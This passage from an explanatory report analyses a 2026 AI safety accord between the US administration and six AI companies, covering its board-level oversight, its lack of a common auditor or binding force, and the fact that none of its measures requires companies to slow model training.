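- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and oversees the controls.

These measures address some of the failures before the Hugging Face break-in, when warnings did not reach the people who needed them. But the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company could choose a less demanding auditor. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

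*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law, according to Hindustan Times.

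None of these measures requires anyone to slow down. A company could set up all four layers of control, pass every audit and still train its next model twice as fast as the last one. Shared standards might slow training if they required companies to finish certain checks before continuing. Even then, a company that ignored the standards would face no legal penalty under the Accord unless Congress or a regulator turned them into law.
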